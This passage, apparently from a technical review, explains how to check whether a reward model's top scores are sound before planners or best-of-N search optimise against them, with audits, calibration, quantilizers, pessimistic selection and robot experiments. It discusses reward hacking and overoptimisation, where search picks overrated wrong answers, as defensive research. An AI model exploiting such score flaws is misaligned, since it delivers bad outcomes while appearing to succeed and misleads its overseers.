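If running a check means a sure loss of 0.3, it is worth running at p = 10% when the possible loss is 8 or 100, but not when it is 1. It is also not worth running when the possible loss is 8 and the designers already have good reason to put p at 1%.

A real check is imperfect. Suppose it detects 80% of unsound tops and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. At p = 10% and a loss of 8, the check is worth 0.55. If the evaluator shares most of the score's mistakes and detects only 20% of unsound tops, the value falls to 0.07. With a loss of 1, even the better check is worth nothing, because a failed result would raise the chance of an unsound top to only 47%, below the 50% break-even point, and the designers would search whatever the result.

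Bakshi and Bose's experiments show how much the stakes can differ between tasks. If hard search gains as much with a sound top as it did with a perfect score, and loses as much with an unsound top as it did with the learned score, it breaks even when the chance of an unsound top is 79% on HalfCheetah, 22% on the drawer with human labels, and 4% on the plate with 500 generated labels. The actual thresholds would usually be lower, because a sound learned score would gain less than a perfect one.

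A check is more valuable the more choices it covers, up to the point where the designers would have noticed the failure anyway. If they would stop the planner after three bad choices, each causing a loss of 8, then at p = 10% a perfect check prevents an average loss of 2.4, however long the planner would have run. The check is worth far more if failures stay hidden for a thousand choices, or if the first failure is irreversible.

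### The conclusion that survives

The argument supports measuring true value among the proposals a planner's search will actually select, using an independent evaluator, before the planner acts on a learned score without review. Designers should do this whenever the result could change their decision and the expected benefit outweighs the effort and expense, which does not mean checking the extreme top of every score. A good result justifies relying on the score only for similar proposals and for searches no harder than the one tested. If nobody can make the measurement, the score may still be sound, but its average accuracy alone doesn't justify letting the planner search hard when a bad choice would do serious harm.

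## How to check the top of a score

To check a score, evaluators run the planner with the same proposals, number of candidates and temperature as in deployment. They then measure the true value of the candidates the search tends to select.

### Choosing and labelling the candidates

For best-of-N, evaluators need prompts like those in deployment and a pool of answers to each. For a robot that replans, they also need the positions the planner reaches when it searches hard, because the drawer planner got stuck in a corner that the starting policy never visited. For a search that works in rounds, they need candidates from both the first and last rounds.

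Scoring a candidate usually takes much less work than finding its true value, so evaluators can score the whole pool and label mainly the top. Suppose they have 256 answers to each of 200 prompts, or 51,200 answers. A random 64 of the 256 answers to a prompt have a 99% chance of including at least one of the 16 with the highest scores. Labels for those 16 therefore almost determine the result of best-of-64, and labeling them for all 200 prompts takes 3,200 judgments. Labeling a few random answers to each prompt gives an estimate of the overall average for comparison.

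If a program or simulator can measure true value, it should be used to evaluate the candidates. Otherwise, the evaluators should be people who did not supply the score's training labels. They should see top-scored and random candidates mixed together, without the scores, because knowing which candidate the planner chose may bias them toward it. If they can't grade candidates individually, they can compare each top-scored one with a random one for the same task. A win rate above 50% suggests that selection helps, but it doesn't show how much worse the top-scored candidates are when they lose.

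Evaluators should also decide in advance what counts as the top and what result would be acceptable. Someone who tries several definitions and reports the most favourable one is selecting partly on noise. *READY or Not* (2026), which describes a procedure for approving AI agents in companies, requires evaluators to fix the tail level, the tolerated loss and the confidence level before they see the results. They must also report how many observations fall in the tail. If there are too few for a precise answer, they must return a verdict of "insufficient evidence" and may not relax the threshold.

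### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues summarise the top of a score in one number, the *tail excess*. It is the average true value in the top fraction d of scores, minus the average over all candidates:

tail excess = (1/d) ∫ Q(u) du − ∫₀¹ Q(u) du, with the first integral running from 1 − d to 1

A negative tail excess means the top-scored candidates are worse than a random pick. Recalibrating the score doesn't change the tail excess, because it depends only on ranks.

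The choice of d can change the sign of the tail excess. In the made-up score from earlier, 49% of all answers are correct but only 10% of the top 1% are, so the tail excess is −39 percentage points at d = 1%. At d = 10%, it is +33 points, because the correct answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles outnumber the incorrect ones in the top 1%. A search over N candidates depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores, so d should be close to 1/N.

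The labelled pool also gives an estimate of how well the planner does at each N. If K candidates are ranked from lowest score to highest, the probability that the best of N random draws from the pool has rank j is

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each candidate's true value by this probability and adding up the results estimates V(N) without bias for every N up to K. Evaluators therefore don't have to run a separate search for each N.

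When we pick the N with the best estimate, that estimate is probably too high because of the optimizer's curse. Gui and colleagues avoid this by splitting the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess is negative in the first half, they limit N to the value that did best there. Otherwise, they keep the full search. They then measure the gain from the limit on the second half. They also repeat the process with the halves swapped, so each pair of task and reward model gives two tests.

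### The audit of 65 pairs

Gui and colleagues applied this procedure to PPE, a public collection of scored answers. It covers five tasks: competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models from 2024. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, which gives 65 pairs of task and reward model. The researchers defined the top as the four highest-scored of the 32 answers.

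The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 pairs, all of them on the Python task.

| Reward model (Python task) | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess, points | Best N | Gain from the limit, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
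| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |

In these six cases, limiting N raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Four of the gains remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many pairs. Across all 65 pairs, the average gain was only 0.9 points because the procedure usually left the search unchanged.

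For four of the six reward models, the best N was 1, which means ignoring the score and taking a random answer. Their ranking accuracy was below 50%, so they ranked incorrect programs above correct ones in most comparisons. These scores were bad across almost their whole range, and an ordinary accuracy test on the same answers would have shown this. No score in the audit clearly ranked most answers well and failed only at the top.

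Tail excess predicted trouble hardly better than ranking accuracy did. Gui and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted where a limit would bring a clear gain on the other half of the prompts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a gain looks riskier than a randomly chosen case without one. It was 0.983 for tail excess and 0.972 for ranking accuracy, and the difference could be due to chance. Only nine of the 130 tests showed a clear gain, so the comparison rests on very few cases.

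Evaluators can measure the spread of the highest scores without labels, but that spread alone had an AUC of 0.355, where guessing gives 0.5. The shape of the scores is also a poor guide. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling 7B's scores on written texts were close to Gaussian, with no sign of a heavy tail, yet it had the most negative tail excess in the audit.

The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and document it. A human evaluator who skimmed them might overrate them as the reward models did, but running them exposes the errors.

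The results depended little on how many answers counted as the top. With the top two answers instead of four, the tail excess stayed negative in all six cases and also became negative in one case on science questions. With the top eight, it rose to just above zero for Eurus. Gui and colleagues also included a crude score based on verbosity as a control, and its tail excess was negative on all five tasks.

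### Calibration from 100 pairs

The audit used thousands of answers that programs could grade automatically. Bakshi and Bose designed a cheaper check for robot planners, which needs only 100 comparisons. An evaluator looks at 100 random pairs of the planner's own proposals and decides which of each pair is better. Let c be the share of pairs that the score orders the same way. The estimated correlation between score and true value is then

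ρ = sin(π(c − 1/2))

The formula assumes that scores and true values are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. For two independent proposals, the difference in score and the difference in true value then also have correlation ρ, and they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Setting this probability equal to c and solving for ρ gives the formula. Agreement of 50% implies a correlation of zero, and agreement of 75% implies 0.71.

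If the score agrees with the evaluator on 60 of 100 pairs, the estimated correlation is 0.31. The standard error is about 0.05 for the agreement rate c and about 0.15 for the correlation. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.58, so 100 pairs are enough to distinguish a useless score from a very good one, but not from a mediocre one. Bakshi and Bose use the estimate to set how hard the planner searches.

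The analysis explains why the planner trusted the drawer score too much when the person who had supplied its training labels also did the calibration. Evaluator errors that are unrelated to the score's errors lower the agreement between the two, so the score looks worse than it is and the planner becomes more cautious. Shared errors raise the agreement, and the score looks better than it is once the covariance between the two sets of errors exceeds about half the variance of the evaluator's errors, assuming those errors are small.

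Ties cause a second bias because the pairs that remain are mostly the easier ones. Suppose the true correlation is 0.31 and the evaluator calls as many ties as the two researchers did, deciding only the 30% of pairs that differ most. Under the Gaussian model, the score then agrees on about 69% of the decided pairs, which the formula converts to a correlation of 0.56. In the drawer test, correcting for ties lowered the estimate enough that the planner searched more gently and opened the drawer in every run, although the shared mistakes remained.

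This calibration measures the score across all proposals, and only about two in 100 random pairs include a proposal from the top 1%. For the top, it relies on the Gaussian assumption, which implies that score and value have the same relationship there as elsewhere. The made-up score ranks the correct proposal higher in 88% of correct-incorrect pairs, which the formula converts to a correlation of 0.93, yet best-of-256 with that score is right only 16% of the time.

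Bakshi and Bose partly allow for this by choosing a search rule that assumes the errors fall wherever they do the most harm. But the rule still depends on knowing how large the errors are, and a rare, very large error barely changes the agreement on pairs. Grossly overrating one motion out of 256 can change the order of at most 0.8% of pairs. They also pool pairs from many positions, so the estimate can be too high for a particular position. They describe the result as an empirical safeguard, not a guarantee.

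Evaluators can use the same 100 comparisons to check the top of the score by pairing each search's winner with a random proposal from that search. This no longer estimates the correlation, but it directly tests whether selection helps.

### How many labels a check needs

The number of labels needed depends on whether the evaluators want to measure an average or rule out rare failures. For an average, suppose they label one winner and one random answer for each of 200 prompts, and about half of the answers are correct. The difference between the two success rates then has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. So 200 prompts are enough to detect a failure as large as Starling's, but detecting a 3-point deficit would take about 2,100.

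Labelling more answers per prompt removes some of the noise that comes from the choice of answers and from differences in difficulty. Gui and colleagues graded all 256 answers to each problem in the answer-only test on MATH-500, which let them measure the tail excess of the top 1% to within 2 points.

Evaluators who find no failures among n independent labels can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 labels and 0.1% for 3,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With one failure the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

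The labels have to be independent. If failures depend mainly on the prompt, 300 labels from 30 prompts give little more information than 30 labels, and the limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Even after 1,000 labels without a failure, the failure rate could be 0.3%. At that rate, the planner's next 1,000 choices would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

### Searches larger than the tested one

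You can learn little about a search over many more than K candidates per prompt by testing a pool of K, because a defect too rare to affect the smaller search can determine most of the results of the larger one.

Adding more prompts doesn't solve this. Suppose the top 0.01% of answers are all wrong. With 500 prompts and 256 answers each, there would be about 13 of these answers, and most of them would rank first for their prompt. Hundreds of other answers would also rank first, and rank alone can't distinguish them from these 13. An answer that ranks first out of 256 may be at the 99.6th percentile or the 99.99th. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

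The best solution is to run the larger search on fewer prompts and judge only the highest-scoring answer to each. Fifty prompts with 10,000 answers each require 500,000 scores but only 50 judgments. If even that is impractical, evaluators have to extrapolate.

Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above s, for each value of s. If the errors are independent of true value, a line that keeps getting steeper suggests a light tail, a straight line suggests a plateau, and a line that flattens suggests that a larger search will eventually do no better than a random pick. They did not try this on the PPE answers, because 32 per prompt were too few.

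Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a related method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which predicts failures across more tasks instead of in larger searches. A query that produced no harmful answer may still have a small probability p of producing one. They measure p for each query in a test set, convert it to −ln(−ln p), and plot this against the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher value. Extending a straight line through the ten riskiest queries then predicts p for the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

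For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.001. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies −ln p by 3/4, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the same ratio holds for two more tenfold steps, −ln p falls to 3.9, so one query in 100,000 has a p above about 0.02.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. The ten riskiest queries thus gave a better forecast than the whole set, but the forecast is still only a rough guide because it can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

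For a planner, the equivalent of p is the chance that a search on a given task ends in a bad choice. Evaluators could estimate it by repeating the search. The forecast would then cover more tasks with the same amount of search on each. Jones and colleagues did not test planners, and their method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. A robot that searches harder can reach new positions, which breaks this assumption.

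*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how such forecasts fail. The forecasts require the line to stay straight up to the deployment scale. If the tail is heavier than exponential on the converted scale, the forecast tends to be too low. The test set must also contain the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about 100.

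They also found the problem in practice. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the actual probability was about 60 times the forecast, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

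Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself until the forecast fits. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must not reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. Nobody has shown that this also works for the errors of a learned score.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the measured risks of test queries to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a danger threshold τ:

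1 − P(risk ≤ τ)ⁿ

If no test query exceeded the threshold τ, the measured share below τ is 100%, so the formula gives zero risk for any n. The formula needs either test queries above τ or an assumption about how the tail continues.

### A measure designed for training

Different errors matter when developers use a score to train a language model instead of to select answers. Shang and colleagues designed *harm-aware accuracy* for training. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts a test example as correct only if the preferred answer scores higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected answer scores below the average score of the language model's own answers. Policy-gradient training generally does not make answers below that average more likely, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm.

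Computing the measure requires estimating that average from answers sampled from the language model. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the result therefore depends on the model that developers intend to train.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model, which stood in for true value. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so it is a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

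Harm-aware accuracy cannot replace tail excess in a large search, because it treats everything above the average alike. If the average score lies at the median, the made-up score has a harm-aware accuracy of about 93%. Repairing its top 1% raises this to only about 94.5%, but raises the share of correct best-of-256 picks from 16% to 90%.

### When to repeat the check

A result applies only to the combination of planner, score and task that was checked. Changing the answering model, which writes the proposals, can change the sign of the tail excess. On the Python task, the tail excess of Eurus was +13.0 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also had a positive tail excess for some answering models and a negative one for others. A developer who replaces the answering model should check the score again, even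 if the score and the task stay the same.

Developers also need a new check after they retrain the score, change the layout of its input or search harder. They need one after training the answering model against the score too, because this can make overrated answers common even if they were previously too rare to find. If developers add the labels from a check to the score's training data, they need fresh labels for the next one.

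Some changes happen without any decision by the developer, such as when users bring new kinds of task. A planner can record the score of each candidate it chooses and alert its operators when one exceeds the highest score in the check. The true value of the planner's choices can fall even when their scores stay within the checked range, so evaluators also need to keep judging a small random sample of those choices.

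## Acting when the top of the score has not been checked

Designers who cannot measure the true value of the highest-scoring actions can still limit how far the planner relies on those scores. Some rules for doing this require more knowledge of the score's errors than others, and the less the designers know, the closer the planner has to stay to its ordinary proposals.

### Safe proposals and an unknown score

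In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for designers who trust the proposals but know nothing about the score's errors. A *quantilizer* ranks its proposals by learned score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 proposals and q = 0.01, it picks one of the top ten.

Selection makes no proposal more than 1/q times as likely as before, so it multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would break the robot. With q = 0.01, the chosen proposal has at most a 10% chance of breaking it. The chance reaches 10% if all the harmful proposals score in the top 1%.

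Best-of-N has a similar limit, because it makes no candidate more than N times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same 10% limit as the quantilizer, but it achieves a lower average score. If scores are Gaussian, its choice averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer, which is the highest average any rule with the same limit can achieve. A quantilizer can also draw more proposals without weakening the limit. With 100,000 proposals, it picks from the top 1,000, while best-of-100,000 could choose a harmful proposal every time.

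The guarantee is useful only against rare harms. In the made-up score from earlier, 51% of all answers are wrong. With q = 0.01, the guarantee limits wrong answers to 100 times that rate, which excludes nothing. The quantilizer would pick from the defective top 1% and be right only 10% of the time. With q = 0.1 it would be right 82% of the time, and with q = 0.5, 88%. The guarantee doesn't help a designer choose among these values.

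Repeated choices weaken the protection too. If each choice can change the situations that follow, a sequence of ten choices with q = 0.5 can become 1,024 times as likely as it was under the proposals. The proposals themselves must also be safe. If a planner generates them by adding noise to a demonstrated motion, the noisy versions may be less safe than the original.

### When designers know the size of the errors

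A designer who knows the standard deviation of the score errors across the proposals can use the Bakshi and Bose bound mentioned earlier to guarantee an improvement in true value.

Let wᵢ be the factor by which the planner raises the weight of proposal i, so that the wᵢ average 1. Let eᵢ be the proposal's score error minus the average error, since an error that all proposals share changes no choice. The apparent gain, measured by the learned score, exceeds the true gain by

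average of (wᵢ − 1) × eᵢ

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of wᵢ − 1 is s, the square root of the chi-squared distance. The root mean square of eᵢ is σ, the standard deviation of the errors. Therefore

true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ × s

No smaller penalty covers every case, because the true gain falls to this limit if the score overrates each proposal in proportion to the extra weight it receives.

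The same inequality implies that no gain can be guaranteed when σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores. The apparent gain is at most s times that standard deviation, so the penalty can cancel all of it, and the safest choice is to weight every proposal equally.

If σ is smaller, the weights with the highest guaranteed gain are

wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c) / λ)

Here λ is a temperature and c is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. Proposals below the cutoff get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far they exceed it. This is gentler than MPPI's usual exponential weighting.

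The best temperature λ satisfies λ × s = σ. As λ falls, the planner moves further from its proposals, and each further unit of distance adds an apparent gain of λ × s. Error in the score can reduce the actual gain by up to σ per unit, so the planner should stop lowering λ when λ × s equals σ. It can check this condition using only its own weights and σ.

The table applies the rule to about 256 proposals whose scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. I calculated the figures from Bakshi and Bose's formulas.

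| Standard deviation of errors | Matching correlation with true value | Share of proposals with any weight | Guaranteed gain with the best weights | Guaranteed gain from the top-scored proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 4% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 15% | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 40% | 0.5 | −5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 88% | 0.06 | −11.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | −13.2 |

In the third row, the best weights reduce the apparent gain from 2.8 to 1.4 but reduce the possible error from 8 to 0.9. A quantilizer that picks from the top quarter moves almost exactly as far from the proposals but guarantees a gain of only 0.4.

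The second column applies when true value is in the score's units and the score's errors are uncorrelated with true value. A gain in true value can then be guaranteed whenever the score and true value are positively correlated. Bakshi and Bose note that this guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. The drawer score with 500 generated labels had a correlation of 0.07, so it belongs close to the bottom row.

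The cautious weights guard against a worst case that may never occur, and they can halve the average gain. If the errors in the third row were Gaussian and independent of true value, choosing the top-scored proposal would gain about 2.1 on average, while using the cautious weights would gain about 1.05.

Designers could search much harder if they knew that the errors had light tails. If the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the penalty is σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence. For one choice out of 256 with σ = 0.5, this is about 1.7 instead of 8, so the top-scored proposal has a guaranteed gain of about 1.1. But designers need evidence about rare, large errors to know that the tails are light, and they usually lack that evidence if nobody has checked the top of the score.

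### Pessimistic selection among answers

Huang and colleagues use weights of the same form for language models, in a method they call *inference-time pessimism*. It works in two stages:

1. The program draws N answers and uses their scores to calculate the cutoff c.
2. It draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first answer it accepts, or an ordinary answer if it has accepted none after N draws.

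The temperature β controls how cautious the selection is, and N only has to be large enough for the program to approximate the intended weights. In best-of-N, by contrast, increasing N produces more good answers but also makes the selection less cautious.

Their guarantee compares the method with any target policy, such as one that usually gives excellent answers. Let ε be the root mean square of the score errors over the language model's ordinary answers, and C the target policy's coverage coefficient, which is its chi-squared distance plus one. With the best β, the method's expected true value falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

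√C × ε

No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller by more than a constant factor. For best-of-N with the best choice of N, the corresponding limit is about (C × ε²)^(1/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. If C = 16 and ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two formulas give 0.04 and 0.12. Pessimism needs about 400 answers to achieve this, compared with about 140 for best-of-N. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the guarantees compare but don't predict accuracy.

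With best-of-N, the possible loss from score errors grows as √N × ε. At ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, it reaches 1, the whole range of true values. With pessimism at a fixed β, the expected true value never drops below a certain level, however large N becomes, though it can still decline with N if it starts above that level.

Best-of-N with a well-chosen N also nearly matches the best possible guarantee when the target policy makes no answer many times more likely than the language model does. In that case, a designer who knows the right N may gain little from the more complicated method.

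In a test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that as N grew, best-of-N first improved on the language model's accuracy and then lost some of that gain. Pessimism did not show this decline. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with their paper, calls pessimism too conservative in practice, pointing out that it struggled to beat best-of-N with the best choice of N for most combinations of language model and reward model.

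Choosing β is also difficult because the best setting depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown. Developers can try several settings and compare the results, but the comparison again requires true values.

### Using the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose the degree of caution for each prompt from the scores alone. They first convert the scores to a scale with a maximum of 1. They then measure how closely the highest scores approach that maximum, using a statistic called the Hill estimator:

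κ = average of ln(gap of the next score below the top K / gap of a top score)

The average is over the top K scores, and a score's gap is its distance from 1. Suppose K = 2 and the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so κ is the average of ln(0.4/0.1) and ln(0.4/0.2), or 1.04. If the scores are 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 instead, κ is only 0.04.

A large κ gives the linear weights of inference-time pessimism, and a small κ gives exponential weights close to those of MPPI. With a temperature of 0.1, exponential weights make an answer that scores 0.9 about 20 times as likely as one that scores 0.6. The linear weights that Hsu and colleagues use make it only 1.4 times as likely. Most prompts get weights between these two.

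They call a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many scores lie near the maximum, not that the errors have a heavy tail. Their argument for caution in such cases compares upper bounds on the loss, so it does not prove that the actual losses follow the same order.

The experiments tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Best-of-N and a softer exponential rule eventually lost accuracy as the number of answers grew, while inference-time pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimism and did not later decline. Results were similar on a set of general instructions, where a separate reward model was used as a proxy for true value.

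Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers, or when the scores form several clusters. The value of κ also depends on where the developer puts the maximum. Halving all three scores in the first example keeps their order the same but lowers κ from 1.04 to 0.20. The method compares κ with its median across prompts, which would also fall, but not necessarily in the same proportion.

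A more basic problem is that the scores do not show which answers are correct. Gui and colleagues prove that the odds of an answer being correct at a given score are

base odds × (density of that score among correct answers / density among incorrect answers)

The distribution of all the scores gives only the weighted sum of the densities for correct and incorrect answers, not their ratio. In an earlier example, correct and incorrect answers were equally common, but incorrect answers outnumbered correct ones by 17 to 1 above a score of 4. If the two groups' scores were swapped, the overall distribution would stay the same, but correct answers would outnumber incorrect ones by 17 to 1 above that score. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat both cases alike, although hard search is harmful in the first and useful in the second.

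Best-of-Tails can still help if bunched high scores usually come with larger errors on the tasks a developer cares about, but someone has to confirm that pattern with true values. In the audit of 65 pairs, the spread of the highest scores predicted trouble poorly. Gui and colleagues did not test Best-of-Tails because the public data lacked the information needed to put the scores on the method's scale.

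### Using some true values

Developers who know the true values of some answers can use them to set the search pressure. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting at which expected true value stops rising. For the made-up score, that would be N = 6. The method can also set the temperature of a softer selection rule. It assumes that expected true value has a single peak, so it could choose the wrong turning point if the curve has several.

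The form of the rule may matter less than reducing search pressure where the score is bad. Gui and colleagues compared their audited limit on N with a rule that picks at random but favours higher-ranked answers. This rule nearly matched the limit's gain on the six pairs where the top-scored answers were worse than average. Across all 65 pairs, it gained 0.7 percentage points and the limit gained 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

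### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The rules so far make the planner less sensitive to the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead changes the score by subtracting a penalty from unusual answers. It trains a small network to predict some of the reward model's internal activations, using ordinary answers from the language model. The network's predictions tend to be accurate for similar answers and worse for unfamiliar ones. The planner then picks the answer with the highest value of

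learned score − weight × squared prediction error

Training the network doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. In the main experiment, a language model with three billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The network learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two test sets were new to it. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

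| Accuracy with 512 answers | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The combined score clearly outperformed the reward model on all three datasets. But on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy was higher when the planner picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model. The results on those two datasets therefore support staying close to ordinary answers more than they support correcting the reward model.

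Some of the improvement may come from choosing answers that follow the required format. The penalty moved the long, badly formatted wrong answer described earlier from first place among 1,000 answers to 996th. It also moved a short, correct answer to another question from 976th to first. Familiar answers are more likely to follow the format, so the penalty could raise measured accuracy without improving the reasoning.

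A more accurate network did not improve the method. One larger network had about half the prediction error of a simpler one, but final accuracy was 80.2% with the larger network and 82.2% with the simpler one. The paper suggests that the larger network also predicted unusual answers well, which made them harder to detect.

The penalty lowers the scores of original solutions as well as mistakes because it cannot separate the two. It also does not correct the score of a familiar kind of answer that the reward model overrates. Developers also have to choose the penalty's weight. On GSM8K, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy at N = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%. Even with the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and then dropped 1.5 points by N = 512, although the paper describes the improvement as steady.

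### Why ensembles miss shared mistakes

A planner with several separately trained copies of a score, called an *ensemble*, can use their average, or subtract a penalty from it when they disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that using ensembles in this way reduced overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar mistakes.

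When scores share mistakes, a gain that the planner calculates as guaranteed can turn out to be a loss. Suppose the scores in the earlier table disagree by 0.25, but their real errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. That is 2.8 times as large, the worst ratio that Bakshi and Bose measured. The planner would concentrate on the top 15% of proposals and calculate a gain of at least 1.1, but with the real errors it could lose about 0.35.

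Ensembles work better when the planner reaches unfamiliar positions where the members have learned different things. On the drawer with generated labels, hard search tended to move the arm into a corner where the score was too high. Subtracting one standard deviation of the ensemble's disagreement raised the return from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. On the drawer with human labels, the same penalty raised the return only from 216 to 261. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the members' scores agreed on that drawer even when they were wrong.

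### The fixes on the robot tasks

Bakshi and Bose compared several of these rules on their robot tasks, and the table gives the true return. The automatic rule adjusts the temperature as the planner runs, and the calibrated rule sets it using 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals, as the previous section described.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 generated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 generated labels |
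|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Average of all proposals | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search, one score | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, linear weights, average of five scores | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Hard search, average minus disagreement | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
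| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The calibrated rule succeeded in every run on all three arm settings, and no other form of search worked well on all three. With human labels, the rule detected no reliable relationship between score and true value and gave every proposal equal weight. But for these results, a simulator with access to true values ranked the pairs. When people ranked them, the outcome depended on whether the same person had supplied the score's training labels.

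The calibrated rule's caution lowered its return on HalfCheetah to 357, compared with 521 for the automatic temperature. Using a perfect score returned 980, so much more improvement was possible. Bakshi and Bose also report that the calibrated rule had a lower return on the window task, where ordinary hard search helped.

In four of the five settings, the calibrated rule did worse than running the cloned policy. Its guarantee is relative to an average proposal, which the added noise makes worse than the cloned policy's own plan. If designers have a default policy that does the task well, using it without search may be the best option.

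The results for single choices explain why the rule was safer. When Bakshi and Bose gave the rule the true size of the errors, it did not lose true value at any of the 2,042 states they tested, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations across settings. Hard search had a higher average gain in ten of the 13 settings, but it had large losses at the worst states. When the error size was instead estimated from 100 ranked pairs, the rule's worst loss was at most 0.22 standard deviations in 12 settings. Where the rule gained more than 0.2 standard deviations with the true error size, it kept 47–93% of that gain with the estimate.

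A guarantee for each choice covers only the 20 steps that the planner looks ahead, so even a perfect one does not guarantee a good episode. On the plate, the losses came after those steps.

Sampling one plan according to the weights, as inference-time pessimism does, worked worse for these robots than averaging the plans. Its return on HalfCheetah was between 167 and 265, below the cloned policy's 412. A program cannot usefully average written answers, such as two proofs.

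### Labelling what the planner finds

The largest improvement on the drawer came from changing the training data. Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 labels but collected them in two rounds. They trained a score on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the planner with it, and labelled 250 pairs from the planner's episodes. Hard search with the new score returned 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. With the penalty for disagreement added, the return rose to 975, above the cloned policy's 898, and the planner opened the drawer in all ten runs.

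The result matches their theory for a simple linear score. In that theory, the number of labels needed to guarantee any gain grows in proportion to how much the planner's proposals vary in ways the labelled pairs did not. Labels from the planner's episodes cover more of that variation, so the planner needs less caution to be equally safe.

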